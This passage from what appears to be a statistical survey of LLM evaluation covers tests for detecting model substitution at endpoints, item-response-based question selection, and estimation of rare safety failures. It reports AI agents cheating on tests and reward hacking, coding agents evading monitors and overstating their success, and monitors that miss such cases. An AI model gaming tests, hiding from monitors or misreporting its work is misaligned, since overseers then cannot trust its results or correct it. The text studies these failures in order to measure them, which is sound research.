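Earlier tests compare longer answers and don't search for sensitive prompts. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two sets of answers by counting the positions at which their tokens match. If answers match more often within each set than between the sets, the models probably differ. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against compressed and watermarked models (a watermark is a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the published versions. *You've Changed* (2025) uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a standard test of whether two samples come from the same distribution, to compare large samples of generated text.

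Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use the same prompts for every endpoint. They point out that border inputs may stop working after a change, so the user has to search for new ones. Border inputs also transfer poorly between models. A border input on one endpoint had 2.4 times the usual odds of being one on another endpoint with the same model, but only 1.07 times if the model was different. Fixed prompts avoid the search but require far more requests. The system detected most deliberate changes at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect that the temperature had been lowered from 0.7 to 0.6.

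A monitor that compares an endpoint only with its own past can't detect a service that served the wrong model from the start. Resellers are a particular concern because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, compare the reseller with a trusted source. They repeatedly prompt both to choose from a short list of numbers, letters or colours, since models differ in how often they choose each option. An audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. *KBF* (2026) makes a similar comparison using questions at the edge of a model's knowledge.

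| Test | Compares the endpoint with | Requests per check | What it reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3IT | its own past | 15 | one token |
| Log-probability tracking | its own past | 10 | log-probabilities for one token |
| Gao and colleagues | a reference model or its own past | 250 | up to 50 tokens |
| Leshin and colleagues | its own past | 800 | a few tokens |
| Miao and colleagues | a trusted endpoint | 250 | a choice from a list |

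### What an alarm means

All these tests detect a change in the distribution of outputs, but they don't show that the model has become less capable or less safe. When Leshin and colleagues flagged a change at one provider, the company confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Miao and colleagues found that a different system prompt or sampling setting could trigger an alarm for some models, even though the model was the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) states that honest providers often make such adjustments without documenting them, and it tries to distinguish these adjustments from the substitution of a cheaper model.

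Gao and colleagues found that, on HumanEval programming problems, the distance between two versions' answers explained about 39% of the variation in their accuracy differences. Some pairs had very different outputs but similar accuracy, often because both versions failed nearly every problem, but in different ways.

The absence of an alarm is also limited evidence that the model is unchanged. A new filter that blocks only dangerous requests would not affect the answer to the letter "x", and neither would a setting that shortens long answers. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the original model. The 2025 paper therefore recommends using cheap monitoring to trigger a more thorough investigation. After an alarm, the user still has to run a capability or safety benchmark with enough questions to detect a change that matters.

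### Choosing questions for their information

The earlier sections covered how best to combine the scores from a fixed set of benchmark questions. Someone searching for border inputs also chooses the questions, which improves the power to detect a change far more than using a better test on badly chosen ones. They can use any question because any difference in the answers counts as a detection. A capability benchmark's questions have to represent the skill, but an evaluator can still choose among those that do.

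Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and university exams, provides a way to do this. In a common version, a model with ability θ answers a question correctly with probability

p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(θ − b))),

where b is the question's difficulty and a, its discrimination, is how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The Fisher information about ability is a²p(1 − p). This is the two-token formula with θ − b as the gap and a in place of 1/τ. A border input thus corresponds to a question exactly at the model's level, and lowering the temperature corresponds to making the question more discriminating.

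*Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) explains that a question is most informative about a model's ability when the model has a 50% chance of answering it correctly, and nearly useless when the answer is almost certain to be right or wrong. A question with a 50% chance provides about five times as much information as an equally discriminating one with a 95% chance (own calculation). Although a success probability is easiest to estimate near 0 or 1, as shown earlier, it hardly changes there when ability changes.

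In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 other models. They then give the model under test the most informative remaining question, update the estimate of its ability, and repeat. For models at successive stages of training, this gave steadier results on MMLU than fifty times as many randomly chosen questions, and better predicted performance on a related benchmark.

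The result is an estimate of ability, not of the benchmark score. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) warns that the percentage of correct answers on the chosen questions may differ from the percentage on the full benchmark, because the questions are informative but not representative. The estimate assumes that a better model improves across the benchmark in the pattern the formula predicts. If a new version improves on only one topic, the selection may include too few questions on that topic to detect the improvement.

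*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the approach to safety tests. It chooses questions separately for each model, and also builds fixed subsets from the questions that were most informative across a group of earlier models. A fixed subset is easier to reuse, but it may contain many uninformative questions for a model that is much safer or less safe than those in the group.

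## Rare safety failures

Many safety tests measure how often a model fails, for example by cheating on a task, helping with a harmful request or overstepping its instructions. A good model passes nearly every run, and a run whose outcome is almost certain provides little information. Detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5% therefore takes far more runs than most safety tests contain.

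### How much one run reveals about a small rate

Each run provides 1/(p(1 − p)) of Fisher information about a failure rate p. This grows as p shrinks, which sounds encouraging, but it measures absolute precision. A standard error of 0.3 points is excellent for a rate of 50% and useless for a rate of 0.1%. With rare failures, people usually want to know about relative changes, such as whether the rate has doubled, so the natural parameter is log p. When log p moves by a small amount θ, p moves by pθ, which multiplies the information by p²:

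I(log p) = p²/(p(1 − p)) = p/(1 − p) ≈ p.

When the failure rate p is small, n runs produce np failures on average, and the relative standard error of the measured rate is about 1/√(np). An evaluator who wants a relative standard error of 10% therefore needs about 100 failures, which takes 10,000 runs when p is 1% and a million when p is 0.01%.

For two models tested on separate runs, the Gaussian plan is

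n = 7.85 [p_A(1 − p_A) + p_B(1 − p_B)]/(p_A − p_B)².

Telling 1% from 1.5% takes about 7,700 independent runs per model. Telling 10% from 15% takes about 680, and telling 0.1% from 0.15% takes about 78,000. In all three cases the better model produces 70 to 80 failures. (These are own calculations, as are all figures below that come with no source.)

### When there are few failures or none

If failures are rare and independent, the number of failures in n trials approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = np, where p is the probability of failure on each trial. This distribution is close to a Gaussian when λ is large and skewed when λ is small. The probability of no failures is e^(−λ).

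A model that fails 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing all of 100 tests. If it does, the usual Gaussian 95% interval for its failure rate runs from 0 to 0. If the 100 tests are repeated many times, these intervals contain the true rate only 63% of the time. If the model fails once in 100 tests, the Gaussian interval runs from −1% to 3%, while the exact Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 0.03% to 5.4%.

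A test with no failures still gives an upper bound. The chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the largest rate that a 95% one-sided bound doesn't exclude:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from −log 0.05, which is 2.996. It becomes 4.7 after one failure, 6.3 after two and 10.5 after five.

Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, planted an approved way of cheating on a test in a code repository and ran the coding agent Claude Code on it 200 times. Claude Code never copied the cheat, so the true rate in that repository is probably below 1.5%. In a smaller experiment, Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told OpenAI's Astra model that a test would measure its own ability at chess. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts. When Hoang's instructions defined "your own ability" as the model's own reasoning,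 Astra used the engine in none of five attempts. If the definition had made no difference, the five attempts without the engine would all have fallen in that group by chance only once in 53,130 times, so the change is real. But the upper bound on the rate after five such attempts is 45% (3/n is a poor approximation for so small an n), so the experiment doesn't show that the behaviour has become rare.

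The bound also makes it hard to show that a model meets a demanding target. To show that a failure rate is below 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. A model with a true rate of 0.05% meets the target but has only a 22% chance of completing those runs without a failure. For an 80% chance, its true rate has to be about a thirteenth of the target rate.

The exact coin-toss test used earlier for disagreements also works for failures when two models have the same number of runs. If one model has no failures, the other again needs at least six for the difference to be significant. With 100 runs per model, the test has only about a 4% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%, whereas the Gaussian formula gives 17%.

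### Cheating rates on Gray Swan's tracker

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One of its benchmarks measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, while Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5.

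According to Faisal, Gray Swan runs each variant of a scenario five times. Some scenarios probably have several variants. With only one per scenario, each model would have 125 runs, and a single failure would give exactly 0.8%, but no whole number of failures would give 1.1% or 4.1%.

The number of runs matters less than it seems to, because runs of the same scenario tend to have similar outcomes. Suppose a scenario has m runs, each with variance σ², and any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances:

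Var(sum) = mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ².

Dividing by m² gives the variance of their average:

Var(average) = (σ²/m) [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, is the factor by which clustering multiplies the number of runs an evaluator needs. Dividing the actual number of runs by it gives the effective number of independent runs. With 25 scenarios and ρ = 0.2, five runs per scenario are equivalent to 69 independent runs, 50 per scenario are equivalent to 116, and the effective number can never exceed 25/0.2 = 125. This limit applies to claims about scenarios of this kind, but an evaluator interested only in these 25 can reduce the noise indefinitely by repeating them.

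Miller found that clustered standard errors on popular benchmarks can be more than three times as large as those that ignore clustering. A factor of three corresponds to a design effect of 9, so an evaluation planned as if its questions were independent would need nine times as many questions to reach its intended precision.

Faisal reports a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5. If it is a 95% interval, the standard error is about 1.7 points, which is what roughly 140 independent runs would give. If the interval also accounts for the choice of scenarios, it suggests that the cheating was spread over several of them. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would have nearly the same average but a standard error of about 4 points. Cheating in a fifth of the runs in each of five scenarios would give a standard error close to 1.7 points.

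The table assumes that every model's result is worth 140 independent runs. A gap of 1.96 standard errors is significant.

| Models compared | Rates | Gap in standard errors | Independent runs per model for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol | 0.8% and 1.1% | 0.3 | 16,400 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.8% and 4.1% | 1.8 | 340 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon | 4.1% and 8.0% | 1.4 | 580 |
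| GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon | 0.8% and 8.0% | 3.0 | 124 |

The tracker's data are enough to distinguish GPT-6.2 Astra from Gemini 4 Neon, but probably not from Fable 5.2, even though Fable 5.2's failure rate is five times as high as GPT-6.2 Astra's. Those rates correspond to about one failure for GPT-6.2 Astra and six for Fable 5.2, and the exact test gives a p-value of 0.125. The much larger gaps further down the list, where Faisal reports rates of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, are too large to be explained by noise.

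Pairing the models' results by scenario would help less here than on a capability benchmark, because most of the differences are zero. A sign test on the scenarios would reach significance only if Fable 5.2 cheated more often than Astra in at least six scenarios and less often in none.

### Errors in counting failures

A low measured failure rate also depends on how carefully someone looks for failures. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to search agents' records for cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor can miss cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at cybersecurity tasks. When models had no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of their successful attempts involved it. Kouremetis cites two earlier audits, which found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4%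 of successful attempts, respectively. The three audits covered different models and counted different things, but sampling error could not explain such a large gap.

False alarms are as damaging as missed cases when the true failure rate is low. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of clean runs. When the true failure rate is 1%, more than half of the flagged runs are clean. These errors raise the number of runs needed to tell a true failure rate of 1% from one of 1.5% from 7,700 to about 19,600. The flagged runs are few enough for a person to check quickly, but finding the missed failures means reading a sample of the runs the monitor passed.

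In large samples, uncertainty about a failure rate comes less from chance and more from how the failure is defined. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of evading monitors in about 2% of them and severe cases of overstating success in about another 2%. If the sessions were independent, the 95% interval around 2% would be only 1.7% to 2.3%. A slightly different definition of "severe" could easily change the rate by more than that.

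### When harm has degrees

An evaluator can grade how harmful each answer is instead of counting failures. If the grades are nearly continuous and heavy-tailed, the theory of small shifts again predicts that far fewer samples are needed to detect a change. But the methods that achieve this give less weight to extreme values, which in a safety test are the severe cases.

If harm scores follow a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the best detector for a small shift gives the same weight to an answer 4 standard deviations above the mean as to one a quarter of a standard deviation above it. A disastrous answer therefore affects the result no more than a trivial lapse does.

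Typical behaviour is also a poor guide to severe cases. Suppose an answer counts as severe if its score is more than 4 standard deviations above the original mean, and a new model raises every score by 0.1 standard deviations. If the scores are Gaussian, the share of severe answers rises by a factor of about 1.5, from 3.2 to 4.8 in 100,000. If the probability of exceeding a score instead falls as the inverse cube of its distance from the mean, the share rises by a factor of only (4/3.9)³, or about 1.08. Under a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, which has this kind of tail, the share rises from 0.31% to 0.33%. Severe answers are then about a hundred times as common as under the Gaussian, but the shift has a much smaller proportional effect on how often they occur.

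Conversely, severe answers can become much more frequent while typical behaviour stays the same. The table gives the number of answers per model needed to detect each kind of change with 80% power, using the Student t distribution.

| Change | Best test for a small shift | Average score | Count of severe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every score rises by 0.1 standard deviations | 785 | 1,570 | 940,000 |
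| Severe answers become twice as common | 6.5 million | 48,000 | 7,600 |

An evaluator who cares about both typical answers and rare severe ones has to test for changes in each, with the threshold for a severe answer fixed beforehand. The average harm score responds to either change and is a reasonable choice when the scores are proportional to the real damage. But on a scale with a top grade, a catastrophic answer may score only slightly higher than a bad one.

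### Estimating rare behaviour from fewer runs

If a service answers a million requests a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, it will give at least one harmful answer on 63% of days. By the rule above, confirming that the rate is no higher than one in a million would take 3 million runs without a failure. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate small probabilities without waiting for failures to happen by chance.

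Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, showed that testing a single answer per request can miss harmful behavior. They gave five models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak (wording designed to get around a model's safeguards). Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next word. It gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal random sampling.

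Their method is importance sampling. They make an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activity, which makes harmful answers more common. They then draw k answers from the unsafe version and correct for the change by weighting each one:

estimated rate = (1/k) Σ w_i h_i, with w_i = p(x_i)/q(x_i).

Here h_i is 1 if answer x_i is harmful and 0 if not, p(x_i) is the probability of that answer under the original model, and q(x_i) is its probability under the unsafe model. A harmful answer that is 100 times as likely under the unsafe model counts as a hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average if the unsafe model can produce every answer the original can. Angell and colleagues keep the weights moderate by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by switching to the original model after the first few words.

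On most requests, 1,000 weighted samples gave about the same failure rate as 10,000 ordinary ones. Across the tests, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and it could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000 from 500 weighted samples. At that rate, 500 ordinary samples would contain a failure only 5% of the time. But the comparison with ordinary sampling is least reliable at such low rates, because even 10,000 ordinary samples contain one failure on average and none 37% of the time.

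Importance sampling can also fail without warning. If the unsafe version seldom gives a kind of harmful answer that the original gives more often, the few such answers in the sample get very large weights. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies this as a cause of high variance, and even complete failure, in estimates from samples that seem to contain plenty of harmful answers. Most samples miss the answers with large weights, so the estimate comes out low and looks precise, as it does when a pilot happens to contain none of the rare failed runs.

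Other methods avoid a separate unsafe model. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, start many answers with the original model and repeatedly shift sampling towards the unfinished ones that seem most likely to turn harmful, judging by the model's internal activity. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) targets probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It splits the rare event into a series of less rare steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. In an ideal case, nine steps with a probability of 1/10 each give one in a billion. With 1,000 independent samples per step, which are harder to get in practice, the relative standard error would be about 28%. Direct sampling would need about 12 billion runs to match that.

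These methods estimate the risk for given requests or a given source of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst request in a much larger set than the one they test. They measure each request's elicitation probability p, which is the chance that it produces the harmful behaviour, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p). Far enough into the tail, extreme value theory suggests that the share S of requests scoring above ψ follows a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

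log S(ψ) = aψ + b.

The method fits a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extends the line. Setting S to 1/n gives a forecast for the most dangerous of n requests. The method records a probability for each request, which gives more information than a single pass or fail, so it can work even when no test run has failed.

To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst case among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

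For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian to all the scores and used it to predict the extremes. Across all sample sizes, the Gaussian fit underestimated the worst case in 72% of forecasts, compared with 34% for the tail method. A Gaussian fit depends mainly on the many harmless requests, which provide little information about the few dangerous ones. The tail method is still unreliable. It was within a factor of ten in 72% of these forecasts, but its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, so the remaining forecasts must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. It also assumes that real users send the same kinds of requests as those in the test set, but attackers who adapt to the model will not.

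### Showing that a model is no less safe

Suppose an old model fails once in 100 runs and a new one fails three times in 100. The difference is nowhere near statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the update left safety unchanged. A 95% interval for the change in failure rate (Newcombe's, which combines two Wilson intervals) runs from a decrease of 2.9 percentage points to an increase of 7.5. With so few runs, the test had almost no chance of detecting a threefold increase in failures.

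A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The evaluator first chooses a margin M, the largest increase in the failure rate that would be acceptable. The starting assumption is that the new model is worse by at least M, and the evaluator rejects it only if the upper end of the 95% interval for the increase is below M. If both models really fail at the same rate p, an 80% chance of passing requires

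n = 7.85 × 2p(1 − p)/M²

runs per model. With p at 1% and M at half a point, that is about 6,200. A small test can no longer produce a reassuring result by accident, because its interval will be too wide.

An equivalence test also requires evidence that the new model is not better by M or more. It suits a developer who wants to show that a change, such as moving a model to new hardware, had no effect. Because both conditions have to hold, the same example needs about 8,300 runs per model. When there are few failures, exact versions of these tests should replace the Gaussian interval.

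On Gray Swan's benchmark, the increase from GPT-6.2 Astra to Fable 5.2 is 3.3 points, and the upper end of its approximate interval is 6.9. The data don't show that the two models' rates differ. They also don't show that Fable 5.2 is no worse, because the interval extends past the 5-point margin.

The margin, meaning the largest acceptable increase in the failure rate, depends on how harmful the failure is and can't be set by statistics alone. Half a point may be acceptable when the failure is skipping a step in a report, but far too much when it is giving instructions for making a weapon. If each release only has to be within half a point of the previous one, the failure rate can rise by 2 points over four releases, so each release should be compared with a fixed reference model.

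Careless measurement also makes a non-inferiority test easier to pass. If a new model's true failure rate is 2% and the old one's is 1%, the increase exceeds a margin of half a percentage point. With a monitor that catches only a fifth of failures, the measured rates would be about 0.4% and 0.2%. That difference is within the margin, so with enough runs the new model will pass. Evaluators can guard against this by planting known failures among the runs and checking how many the monitor finds.
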